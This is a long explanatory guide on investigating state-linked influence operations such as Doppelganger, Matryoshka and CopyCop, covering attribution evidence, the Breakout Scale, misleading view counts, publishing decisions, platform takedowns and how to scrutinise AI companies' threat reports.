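The strongest link between the Social Design Agency and the fake sites was a set of at least 27 invoices the agency had for translations. The invoices listed the translations by file name, and the names matched headlines on the sites. One invoice from December 2023 included "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and the fake *Washington Post* carried an article with almost the same title. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a company to pay for translations of articles that then appear on a forged newspaper site.

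The money trail was less conclusive. Whoever leased the domains used the names of four invented customers and often paid with cryptocurrency. Investigators followed the payments to an exchange account whose owner had provided Russian identity documents. But he told them he moved money for people he didn't know, so they could trace the payments only as far as a middleman.

The login times were even weaker evidence. Most roughly matched office hours in Moscow, but Istanbul and Nairobi keep the same hours. One of the invented customers leased domains at times ranging from 4:22 a.m. to 6:08 p.m. Moscow time, a span of nearly 14 hours, which is longer than a normal working day.

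To show who directed the work, the FBI relied on notes that Ilya Gambashidze, the head of the Social Design Agency, took on at least 20 meetings at Russia's Presidential Administration. The notes describe an official with the initials SVK approving and rejecting ideas. The FBI agent inferred, with good support, that this was Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, based partly on the initials and the official's role in the meetings.

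The affidavit also cites records from Meta indicating that the operators had used AI to make images and videos for advertisements attacking American politicians. This evidence does not cover the articles on the cloned sites.

An affidavit presents only the government's side, and the agent had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Justice Department based the seizures on money-laundering and trademark law, not on the articles being false. The operators soon registered replacements, and DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes the network as active this year.

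Leaked files support the FBI's account of who was in charge. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes chats in which a senior official, Sofia Zakharova, dealt with the agency's funding and waited for approval from "SVK". She used the alias "Kristin Kiler", but the reporters identified her from a leaked spreadsheet, and colleagues in the chats called her Sofia.

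A forger could invent a chat, so reporters look for details that they can check elsewhere. One file describes an operation in September 2025 to leave pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris. It contains previously unpublished photographs of the heads, taken before they were delivered. A court in Serbia had separately convicted three men over the attacks and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. These details make the file credible, but they don't verify every statement in the leak. Many documents have no named author, and Laine and colleagues could not always tell whether a plan came from the agency, the administration or someone else.

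Leaks can also confirm outsiders' earlier work. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined 480 leaked screenshots of the agency's Facebook advertising accounts with more than 8,000 advertisements that investigators had already found. It estimated that Meta had earned at least $338,000 from the agency's propaganda in the EU after the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023.

### When the language gives operators away

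Bad translations sometimes reveal the language an operator works in. An International Burke Institute article called a German government of red, yellow and green parties the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, and an English or German writer would have no reason to use the Slavic word *svetofor*. OpenAI concluded that the article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language. The promoters' Russian prompts were stronger evidence of a connection to Russia.

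ISD found a similar mistake in a Spanish-language Matryoshka post about a candidate from Germany's Free Democratic Party. The post called the party the "SvDP" instead of using its German initials, FDP. Maristany de las Casas explains that "SvDP" is short for the party's Russian name, *Svobodnaya demokraticheskaya partiya*. The post was probably translated into Spanish from Russian.

Neither slip would be enough for an attribution by itself. Russian is widely spoken outside Russia, including by people who oppose its government, and an operator could plant a Russian word to mislead investigators. A slip is most useful when other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. For Matryoshka, that evidence includes its reuse of the same videos in several elections and its choice of targets. The German campaign attacked parties that had governed but left out the AfD and BSW, both of which want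 closer ties with Moscow. This suggests whom the operators wanted to help, but it doesn't show who employed them.

Models can now remove many of these clues, as the institute's promoters asked ChatGPT to do, but only from the text they receive. The slip was in one of the website's articles, which OpenAI found its models had not written. An operation that uses several tools has to clean up each tool's output, as well as the operation's file names and account profiles. CopyCop, for example, uploaded images with Cyrillic file names that analysts traced to headlines on a Russian news site.

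If operators remove every slip, investigators will have to depend more on redirects, hosting, payments and working hours, which a language model can't hide by rewriting a post. Operators can hide these too, though it takes more effort. They may also become harder to catch through leaks. After files leaked in 2024, Zakharova demanded to know why anyone had taken notes at closed meetings, and the agency's security staff later discussed disconnecting webcams and microphones on office laptops.

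### A claimed capability is not a campaign

A leak can show what a company says it can do without showing that it has done it. In 2025, documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that the consultancy Pamir Consulting alleges has links to China's military. GoLaxy claimed to use AI on a large scale to collect data, profile users and write messages tailored to them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy took this as a sign of what such companies are trying to build, but as of November 2025 they had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one GoLaxy described.

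In the Doppelganger case, investigators could match the Social Design Agency's invoices to articles online. No one has yet found comparable evidence for GoLaxy, such as a message in the leaked files that also appeared on a real account, or a list of accounts whose posts fitted the plan. For now, an accurate report would say that GoLaxy claimed to have the system, not that it was using AI to manipulate a particular public.

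The same caution applies to the agency's own plans. Its 2026 projects included "AI News", which was supposed to produce hundreds of videos for France across six social networks. The agency apparently never carried out some other leaked plans, including one to desecrate a statue of Charles de Gaulle and blame Ukrainian nationalists.

### A disputed attribution

CopyCop shows how an attribution can change. In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Clemson researchers had connected new websites, with names like the Miami Chronicle, to DCWeekly, a known disinformation site. Citing the researchers and US officials, the newspaper linked the new sites to remnants of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm once owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin. John Mark Dougan, an American who had fled to Russia in 2016, replied that he owned the sites and that they were not part of a Russian operation.

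Two months later Recorded Future agreed that the sites were connected to DCWeekly, but found little to support the link to the troll farm. The only evidence was that the sites had promoted a foundation Prigozhin had previously financed. This is weak evidence, since a sympathiser would do the same. The analysts said only that the network was probably run from Russia and aligned with its government.

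Later evidence pointed instead to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* attributes part of the network to Dougan and cites findings by the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury that connect him to the GRU and to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the computers that ran the network's AI models. These findings contradict Dougan's denial and make the troll farm a less likely sponsor, though some of its former staff could still have been involved.

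Even the newer account may be incomplete. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject argues from the 2026 files that the operation also coordinated with the Presidential Administration. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* connects the Social Design Agency to a false story that Zelensky had bought a flat. The GRU and the administration could have worked together, or the agency could have taken credit for someone else's hoax. The finding that the original twelve websites had the same operators holds under either explanation.

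## Measuring reach, publishing and getting accounts removed

Investigators can find out who runs a campaign without knowing whether anybody noticed it. They need to check its reach before they publish, because publicity may give an unnoticed campaign its first real audience.

### The Breakout Scale

Many investigators grade a campaign by how far it has spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for this purpose and explains it in a chapter of Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). The grade depends on how many communities have seen the content and how many platforms, including traditional media, carry it. A community here means people who get their news from the same place, such as a Facebook group or a local newspaper.

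| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that only retweet each other |
| 2 | Several platforms but no new communities, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any reaction |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
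| 4 | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that included two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, presented trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| 6 | It affects policy, diplomacy or events offline, or credibly threatens to | Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by Indian Chronicles, a pro-India operation |

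The categories don't depend on audience size. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category 1 if nobody shares its posts elsewhere, because it reaches only people who already agree with it. A story with few readers goes straight to Category 5 if an election candidate repeats it. Volunteers can use the scale because newspaper articles and speeches are public, while most of a platform's audience data is not.

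A long campaign can reach different categories at different times. Nimmo compares two videos from Spamouflage, a pro-China operation. A Facebook page with no followers posted one, and a cluster of Twitter accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures retweeted it to each other. That video was Category 2. Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted the other to 1.7 million followers, which made it Category 5. Reporting only the higher category would make Spamouflage sound much more successful than it usually was.

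New evidence can also lower a rating. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other outside researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fake. The operators had used technical flaws to add material to the websites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

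OpenAI puts most of the operations it finds in Category 1 or 2. It reported its first high-impact cases in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI put a Russian operation, Dark Clark, in Category 5. Its operators ran a supposed Latin American think tank whose local employees apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. During protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

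The Iranian operation, rated Category 4, used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Many of the articles got few comments or shares. An operation can therefore be rated Category 4 even if few people read its articles. Similarly, an official denial is evidence that a rumour worried the authorities, but not of how many people believed it.

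Matryoshka is difficult to rate. Its posts rarely spread on their own, which suggests Category 2, but CheckFirst counted more than 250 articles about its fakes. Debunks aren't the uncritical coverage that Category 4 requires, but they can bring a claim to new audiences, which Nimmo describes as the crucial factor. Careful investigators could rate the operation differently, so they should publish their reasons along with the number.

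The scale works poorly for operators who don't want to go viral. A persona that spent six months gaining the trust of 40 people in a local group would still be in Category 1. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses a company, reported by Anthropic in 2025, whose fake personas promoted political messages for clients. Anthropic argued that assessing such work requires measuring relationship building and community integration. The paper proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, and information that AI models have absorbed. Other schemes include the Impact-Risk Index, which EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* compares with Nimmo's. Investigators should name the scheme they used, because scores don't translate directly between schemes.

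### Why view counts mislead

Platforms often count a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it. Operators can also buy views and likes from services that generate them automatically. Maristany de las Casas describes a Matryoshka post on X that had 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments. It was the only post from an account with two followers.

A platform's recommendations sometimes bring an unknown account a large audience, so 110,200 views on a post from an account with two followers don't prove that anyone paid for them. The timing of views and likes is better evidence. Another Matryoshka post had nine views just after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later. ISD also found that all the likes on one post arrived in a single burst within an hour of publication. A post that people are sharing usually gains likes more gradually and gets some comments.

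Sometimes normal use can't explain the engagement numbers. In 2025 ISD found Matryoshka videos on TikTok with ten times more likes than views, according to the Odessa Journal. The operators had presumably bought likes but not enough views to match.

Bought engagement may lead a recommendation system or a journalist to treat a post as popular, and it may also impress the client. An investigator who reports the view count without checking it gives a contractor like the Social Design Agency more press coverage to add to its folder.

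Investigators learn more by recording views, likes, shares and comments several times on the first day, then looking at who is responding. Ten replies from people with long, varied posting histories are better evidence of an audience than 100,000 views.

### Harder cases

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that the AI-enabled operations they reviewed had limited success in reaching real people. Yet one of them, Shadow Play, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers across at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels. Its more than 4,500 videos used AI voiceovers and averaged about 27,000 views each. Some had no comments, while others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

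That is good evidence that Shadow Play had no active community of fans, but weaker evidence that nobody watched, because many people watch videos without commenting. If only 5 percent of the views were real, that would still be 6 million. YouTube could estimate the real share from viewing times and account records, but outsiders can't.

An average can also hide a few successful posts. Stop News's videos had between 87 and 63,300 views. The operation's main X account had only 172 followers and got no more than four retweets on any post. CopyCop's posts generally got little engagement, except for the one about King Charles's former home.

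*Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what looks like a much more engaged audience. The researchers studied 19 Bluesky accounts they suspected of spreading Iranian narratives in March 2026, during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. Posts that played on divisions within Western countries averaged 150 reposts, 470 likes and 28 replies. More than 3,000 different accounts reposted one of the 19.

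Only about 58 percent of the posts in the dataset came from the 19 accounts. The rest were other people's posts that those accounts had shared, so the averages may partly reflect the popularity of ordinary users. The researchers chose the accounts because they behaved like known Iranian ones and do not claim that Iran ran them. Polling also found that 61 percent of Americans disapproved of the war, so posts against it would have found a large audience whoever wrote them.

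ISD saw no notable organic engagement with Matryoshka in the second quarter of 2025, but it looked only at posts that were still online. By then X had removed 73 percent of the sample, and TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90 percent.

### Reach and persuasion

A campaign may reach many real people without changing their minds. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can measure influence only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the campaign. View counts and network maps can help with that comparison but can't replace it.

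Small effects are very hard to detect with this comparison. Suppose that seeing a campaign changes support for a candidate by one percentage point in a close race. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 39,000 people who saw the campaign and 39,000 similar people who did not. They would need almost 4 million in each group to detect a change of a tenth of a point, which could still decide a very close election.

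Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) ran one of the few direct tests of a real operation's effects, studying the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter during the 2016 US election. They surveyed about 1,500 American users and checked which of the agency's posts could have appeared in those users' feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. However, a sample of that size could have missed a small effect, and the agency did not have language models at the time.

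Experiments with newer AI show that it can persuade people under some conditions. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses research in which conversations with AI changed which candidates voters preferred. AI conversations that used evidence also reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. But an operator would first have to get voters into a conversation, and Matryoshka's videos aren't designed to do this. Accounts that reply to individual users, like those Clemson found on X in 2024, are closer to the experiments, but only if users answer them.

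DiResta (2026) judges in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The October cases from Latin America support the first claim, since real outlets and governments responded to the fakes, but they don't settle whether the campaigns changed public opinion. An accurate report would say how many people probably saw a campaign, give the evidence that those people were real, and claim that the campaign swung an election only if someone has measured that effect.

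### Whether to publish

Matryoshka's operators welcome even coverage that labels their work as fake, and Gilbert describes getting such coverage as their ultimate aim. Every debunk also takes up time that a newsroom could have spent on something else.

Investigators have four main options, which they can combine.

| Option | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Debunk each fake | Gives the facts to people who have already seen the claim | Introduces an obscure claim to new people |
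| Expose the whole campaign | Teaches readers to recognise later fakes | Makes the operators look important |
| Warn people in advance | Reaches them before the fakes do | May encourage them to distrust genuine news too |
| Say nothing publicly, but tell the platforms | Gives the fakes no extra audience | Leaves the public relying on the platforms to act |

A separate debunk makes sense when a claim is already spreading among real users or could cause immediate harm, like a false report that a city is about to lose its water. It may also be fair to someone the operators have named. During the German campaign, one Matryoshka account made four very different allegations against the same local candidate in three weeks. The broadcaster ZDF contacted the authorities, who confirmed that no proceedings were under way. The posts probably had few real readers, but a candidate in a small town could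 still suffer if a few neighbours believed them.

For most of Matryoshka's fakes, describing the campaign is better than covering each one separately. Atanasova and colleagues advise journalists not to report on isolated fakes without explaining the operation behind them. Readers who know that Matryoshka puts stolen news logos on short videos can recognise the next fake, whatever it claims. The article needs only one or two examples, shown as marked screenshots without links to the originals.

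But describing the campaign can also help the operators. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, told the Lawfare podcast that fear of influence operations has attracted more contractors to the business, making the threat more real. Maristany de las Casas similarly says that media attention to Matryoshka shows its funders that the operation still matters. Investigators can limit this effect by reporting a campaign's failures as prominently as its successes. For example, the headline "Russian network paid for fake views" does less to advertise the contractor than "Russian network floods German election."

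Advance warnings work best against operators who repeat themselves. Matryoshka reuses its doctored celebrity videos, so an election office could show voters the format weeks before the fakes arrive, without repeating any allegation about a candidate. ISD expects such exposure to help people resist the tactics, but it did not test whether German voters who read a warning were less likely to believe the videos.

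Nimmo bases the decision about when to publish on the Breakout Scale. Investigators may do better to keep watching a Category 1 or 2 operation until they are confident who runs it. At Category 3, they should usually tell the platforms first, since a public report could push the operation into Category 4. Categories 5 and 6 are more likely to justify publishing immediately.

Investigators can document a campaign without publicising it. Researchers documented Secondary Infektion's habits while almost nobody was reading its forgeries. Because of that work, investigators could recognise the operation when the trade documents reached Corbyn just before the 2019 British election. Investigators can keep such records private or share them with other researchers, and publish them if the campaign reaches a wider audience.

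### What platforms do after a report

A platform can act faster if investigators send it the address of every account, saved copies of the posts, and the evidence connecting the accounts. Atanasova and colleagues also encourage people and organisations impersonated by the operators to complain through the platforms' formal procedures. A newspaper, for instance, can object to the use of its logo without proving who runs the account.

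Responses to reports on Matryoshka have varied by platform and over time. The table includes Bluesky's own totals, which also cover other state-linked operations.

| Period | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to May 2025 | Bluesky | Suspended 65% of the fake accounts |
| May 2025 | TikTok | Demoted 13 accounts after 3 million views, and later removed them |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | X | Took "minimal action", according to CheckFirst and Reset Tech |
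| January to March 2025 | X | Removed 20% of ISD's sample of posts |
| April to June 2025 | X | Removed 73% of ISD's sample |
| April to June 2025 | TikTok and Bluesky | Removed over 90% of ISD's sample |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | Bluesky | Removed 8,526 accounts, most within hours of their first post |

X improved greatly in spring 2025. ISD suggests that platforms may have become more aware of the operation, or that its bots had become so obvious that automated systems caught them. Neither explanation shows that X was responding to researchers' reports. In August 2026, before Sweden's election, Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* found that X had acted only after researchers flagged posts that had already spread. This is a poor result for a company with duties under the DSA, and it means volunteers are doing some of X's monitoring for free.

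The number of views before removal is often more useful than the removal rate, because a platform could delete every fake a week late and achieve very little. Bluesky said that posts had averaged about 50 views before it acted, according to Digital Today's *Bluesky blocks 8,526 influence accounts over 1 year, targeting state-linked activity* (2026). If that average applies to each account, the 8,526 accounts received about 426,000 views in total, a seventh of what TikTok recorded for 13 accounts. The difference is striking, even though some of the TikTok views were probably bought and Bluesky's figure is self-reported.

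More removals can also mean that operators have become busier. Bluesky deleted 4,907 Matryoshka accounts between January and May 2026, roughly double the previous year's pace. In the same period, Matryoshka's operators began hijacking real Bluesky accounts. They probably used passwords leaked from other services, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign*.

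When an operation uses hijacked accounts, removing them also harms their owners. Pamela Wood, a political reporter at The Baltimore Banner, was on holiday in April 2026 when Bluesky suspended her account, The Star reports. Someone had used it to post a fake *New York Post* story connecting Ukraine to the man charged with trying to assassinate Donald Trump. Investigators should tell the platform which accounts they think are stolen, so it can return them to their owners, and should not publicly list those accounts as bots.

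Mastodon is a decentralised network of thousands of separately run servers, so no single company can remove an account from all of them. CheckFirst's *Roska bridge* (2026) describes accounts that posted pro-Russian material on Mastodon and used a service called a bridge to copy it to Bluesky. Most of the material came from the Pravda network, which grew out of the sites that VIGINUM called Portal Kombat. Bluesky can delete its copy, but the original stays online unless the Mastodon server's administrator removes it too.

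In *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services*, IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, followed one network from 571 accounts in October 2025 to 2,500 the following April. By January its staff had stopped reporting accounts individually because it took too long. Instead, they offered server administrators a shared database and listed abandoned servers that others could block completely. Blocking a server removes hundreds of fake accounts at once, but it also cuts off any real users there.

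Operators also benefit when platforms don't share what they know. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls the Stanford Internet Observatory finding that accounts Meta had identified as part of influence operations were still active on X, including 81 linked to China. By early 2024 X had largely stopped taking part in the industry's information sharing. An investigator who reports a network to one platform should therefore send the same evidence to the others.

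### Whether operators stop

An influence operation can return and change its methods after it is exposed. OpenAI and Meta reported on the Stop News operation in 2024, and OpenAI banned its accounts. A year later its operators were using ChatGPT again to write for the same fake news outlets, but they asked for far fewer images and more video scripts. VIGINUM also found that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since the two reports.

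The operation survived, though the reports may have made its operators more careful with images. But OpenAI had also banned the accounts that made many of those images, and short videos were becoming more attractive to everyone, so the change doesn't show how much the publicity achieved.

Other measures have had limited effects too. The Social Design Agency continued to advertise on Facebook after the EU sanctioned it, and Doppelganger's operators replaced the domains that the US government seized. Matryoshka has been publicly known since January 2024. By September 2026, its activity before the German state elections matched its campaigns around the Hungarian and Armenian national elections, and it had already begun targeting France's 2027 presidential election.

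American prosecutors have used sanctions law, money-laundering law and the Foreign Agents Registration Act against foreign operators. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) calls this reactive and says it leaves most of the infrastructure alone. A prosecutor also needs a named defendant, usually one who will never leave Russia or Iran. Although the operators return, seizures and bans cost them money and slow them down, and an account that takes months to build loses its followers when a platform removes it.

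A proper test would compare an operation before and after exposure with a similar one that nobody exposed. Suppose the exposed operation published 300 posts in the month before a report and 180 in the month after, while the other fell from 200 to 150. Without the report, the exposed operation would probably also have fallen by a quarter, to 225. The report would then account for the drop from 225 to 180, which is 20 percent rather than the full 40 percent. Researchers would also have to collect posts quickly. If the platform deleted posts faster after the report, slow collection would show a fall even if the operators were publishing as much as before.

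People are quick to see such effects without making the comparison. In October 2026, social media users claimed that Ukrainian strikes on data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced bots supporting the AfD, Trump's movement and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) also found that the evidence did not support the claim, and warned that shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to check.

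## Checking company threat reports

AI companies and platforms decide which cases to include in their threat reports, and readers usually can't inspect the prompts and login records behind those cases. Readers can check some claims themselves, then work out how much of the rest depends on trusting the company.

### What each company publishes

The entries below for Google, TikTok, Microsoft and X describe their practice in 2025.

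| Company | How often it reports | What it discloses | Account lists or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least four times in 2026 | How operators used ChatGPT, example posts, estimated reach | Names some websites and accounts, often without a full list |
| Anthropic | Three times in 2025, then in September 2026 | How operators used Claude, how Anthropic found them, estimated reach | Samples of websites and accounts; partners get more |
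| Meta | Twice a year | Origin, targets, number of accounts, often advertising spending | Technical traces on GitHub, a site for sharing code and files |
| Google | Quarterly | Number of YouTube channels removed, with a short description of each campaign | No channel lists |
| TikTok | About monthly | Number of accounts and followers, likely origin, target | No account lists |
| Microsoft | Irregularly, more often near elections | Analysis of state-backed operations | Some website names |
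| X | No regular reports | Occasional announcements | No new archives |

X has cut back the most on sharing data. Between 2018 and 2021, when it was still Twitter, it released archives of posts from state-linked operations it had removed. The archives let outsiders check its conclusions, and researchers still use them to test ways of detecting coordination.

Meta published a report on coordinated inauthentic behaviour almost every month in 2021, later every quarter, and now twice a year. The August 2026 report also covers scams, terrorist groups, spyware and misuse of Meta's AI, leaving 14 pages for influence operations. It mostly describes the first half of the year, so the public may have waited until August to read about a network that Meta removed in January.

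OpenAI's reports now cover fewer cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, described seven cases, four of them influence operations. The June, August and October reports described one or two each. Anthropic's last two reports were about ten months apart. Its account of false claims made about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election was published a year after the vote.

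Brandt, who previously directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI companies should report regularly, as social media companies learned to do. Regular reports would give researchers leads and help them follow an operation over time. They are also easier to combine. For example, the *CIB & ATP Enforcement Intelligence Dashboard* draws on 71 Meta reports to list 214 operations from April 2018 to the end of 2025, with advertising spending for 156 of them.

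### Five questions to ask

1. How did the company choose its cases? Anthropic picked notable and novel ones, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like.
2. Out of how many? Nine published cases could be nine out of ten or nine out of a thousand. Without the total, readers can't tell whether operations are becoming more common or the company is publishing more of them.
3. What evidence can readers examine? With web addresses, account names and saved pages, other people can repeat the work. Screenshots are less useful, and readers have to take a description of a prompt on trust.
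4. Who confirmed it with different evidence? News articles that repeat a report add no confirmation, but another company's records can. According to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), a tip from Google's analysts led Meta to an Iranian network. Meta then found links to STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI and Microsoft had reported in 2024.
5. What does the company gain? Every threat report advertises the company's own security work, and some also support its position in a political debate. Readers should ask what it might prefer to leave out, too. For example, it was CheckFirst that estimated how much Meta had earned from the Social Design Agency's propaganda.

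A company can have a strong motive and still be right. Its motive helps readers decide which claims need the most checking.

### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI presented this case in August 2026 as unusually elaborate. It did not say how many other operations it had found in the same period. The supposed Israeli research institute's social media posts typically got few views, though the Telegram channels connected to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

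The strongest evidence is public. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, and anyone can compare them with the originals. If OpenAI chose the sample at random, the share of copied articles across the website was probably between about 82 and 98 percent. But OpenAI did not explain how it chose the sample, and if its investigators started with suspicious articles, the true share could be lower.

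Fortune magazine made its own checks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that two of the institute's listed experts had died before it existed. A third, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, said she had no connection with it. After OpenAI published its report, the website changed the credit on the migration article from the food scientist to one of the article's real authors, which suggests that whoever ran the site was following the coverage.

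Fortune also searched the Wayback Machine and found nothing published on the site before October 2025, although OpenAI's sample included articles from September. The institute may have backdated some articles, or the archive may have missed them, since it saves pages only from time to time.

Fortune misreported one of OpenAI's findings. It wrote that all 34 articles had the wrong authors' names, but OpenAI had found that all 34 were copied and only some were misattributed. Investigators should quote the original report rather than a news story about it.

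Brandt adds that the website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, where she works, and that none had heard of the institute. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, denied being the institute's partner. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed reporting on the case by the French newspaper *Le Monde*, arguing that other people's use of its work did not prove "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose".

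Outsiders can't fully answer that objection. The copied articles and unwitting experts show that the website misled its readers, but not who ran it. The main evidence of a connection to Russia is the language of the prompts and the origin of the ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI has not released the records others would need to check either.

Meta's confirmation is useful because the company had its own records, although it started with information from OpenAI. According to Brandt, Meta also found that the operators had tried to post fake papers by invented authors on real research-sharing websites.

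The evidence that the institute was deceptive is strong even without OpenAI's private records. The evidence that people in Russia promoted it is credible but depends heavily on OpenAI. Nobody has publicly established who controlled the institute. OpenAI had no obvious stake in the institute's arguments, though it could take credit for exposing the institute.

### The data-centre campaign

OpenAI had a much more direct interest in the subject of its June report. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Users in the first group posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills. They posted comments and comic strips on X alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks these users probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial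 government clients.

The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI connected them to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, so the company was investigating people who appeared to be attacking it.

OpenAI needs data centres and has a financial interest in how governments regulate AI. The company spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024, according to Futurism. The June report describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership, which is also an argument for building more infrastructure.

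The report includes screenshots and some hashtags, but no list of accounts. The missing list matters most for the claims about stolen data, because OpenAI's models did not write those posts and OpenAI had to rely on public behaviour. For example, accounts from both groups quoted the same post within a few hours of each other, and all the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025. Outsiders could have tested this connection if OpenAI had named the accounts, but X appears to have suspended them all. X seems to have acted independently, which supports OpenAI's view that the accounts were fake but does not show who ran them.

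OpenAI nevertheless gave the activity the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale. Most posts had little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. It also called the debate about data centres legitimate. OpenAI's finding of almost no audience is more believable because the company would have had a reason to claim a larger one if it had wanted to blame China for public opposition to data centres.

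SlashGear's headline, *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, will still give some readers the wrong impression, because OpenAI did not make that claim. X made a similar claim about Chinese bots, and Darren Linvill's doubts were about X's announcement, not OpenAI's report.

Companies have less reason to investigate campaigns that help them. The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, exposed a news site called The Wire by Acutus, which used bots posing as journalists to get quotes from real people. The site had published 94 articles, and an AI detector classified 69 percent as entirely machine-generated. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* connects the site to a political fundraising group associated with OpenAI. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the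 links to the company circumstantial. The case shows why people outside the industry need to investigate such campaigns, though it doesn't show that OpenAI directed the site.

### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report says how the company found each influence operation. It found seven through its own monitoring and investigations, and two through tips. Anthropic itself assigned the Breakout Scale ratings below.

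| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Rating | What no outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio scripts in the Central African Republic | Tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner | 4 | Requests for staff contracts demanding loyalty to the president and Russia |
| About 70 fake news sites run by LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Own investigation | 2 | Instructions for slanting each story |
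| Fake accounts run by a Turkish company in Malaysia | Own monitoring | 2 | A request for one million artificial views for the prime minister's account |
| Four people writing for Russian state media | Own monitoring | None | The editing instructions behind articles and broadcasts |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Own investigation | 3 | Internal plans for influence work abroad |
| Fake news supporting Bangladesh's Awami League | Own investigation | 3 | A program named "fake_news_3.py" |
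| Impersonation linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Own investigation | 2 | Instructions to imitate an activist in private chats |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 | Requests for "grassroots" posts in batches of 50 |
| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to the United Arab Emirates | Own investigation | 3 | A file naming senior officials as the intended recipients |

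Outsiders could have found much of the LKM operation. It registered its websites over ten weeks and hosted them together. In September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic published a sample of the sites, which others can compare. But even Anthropic could not identify the customers who paid for the articles.

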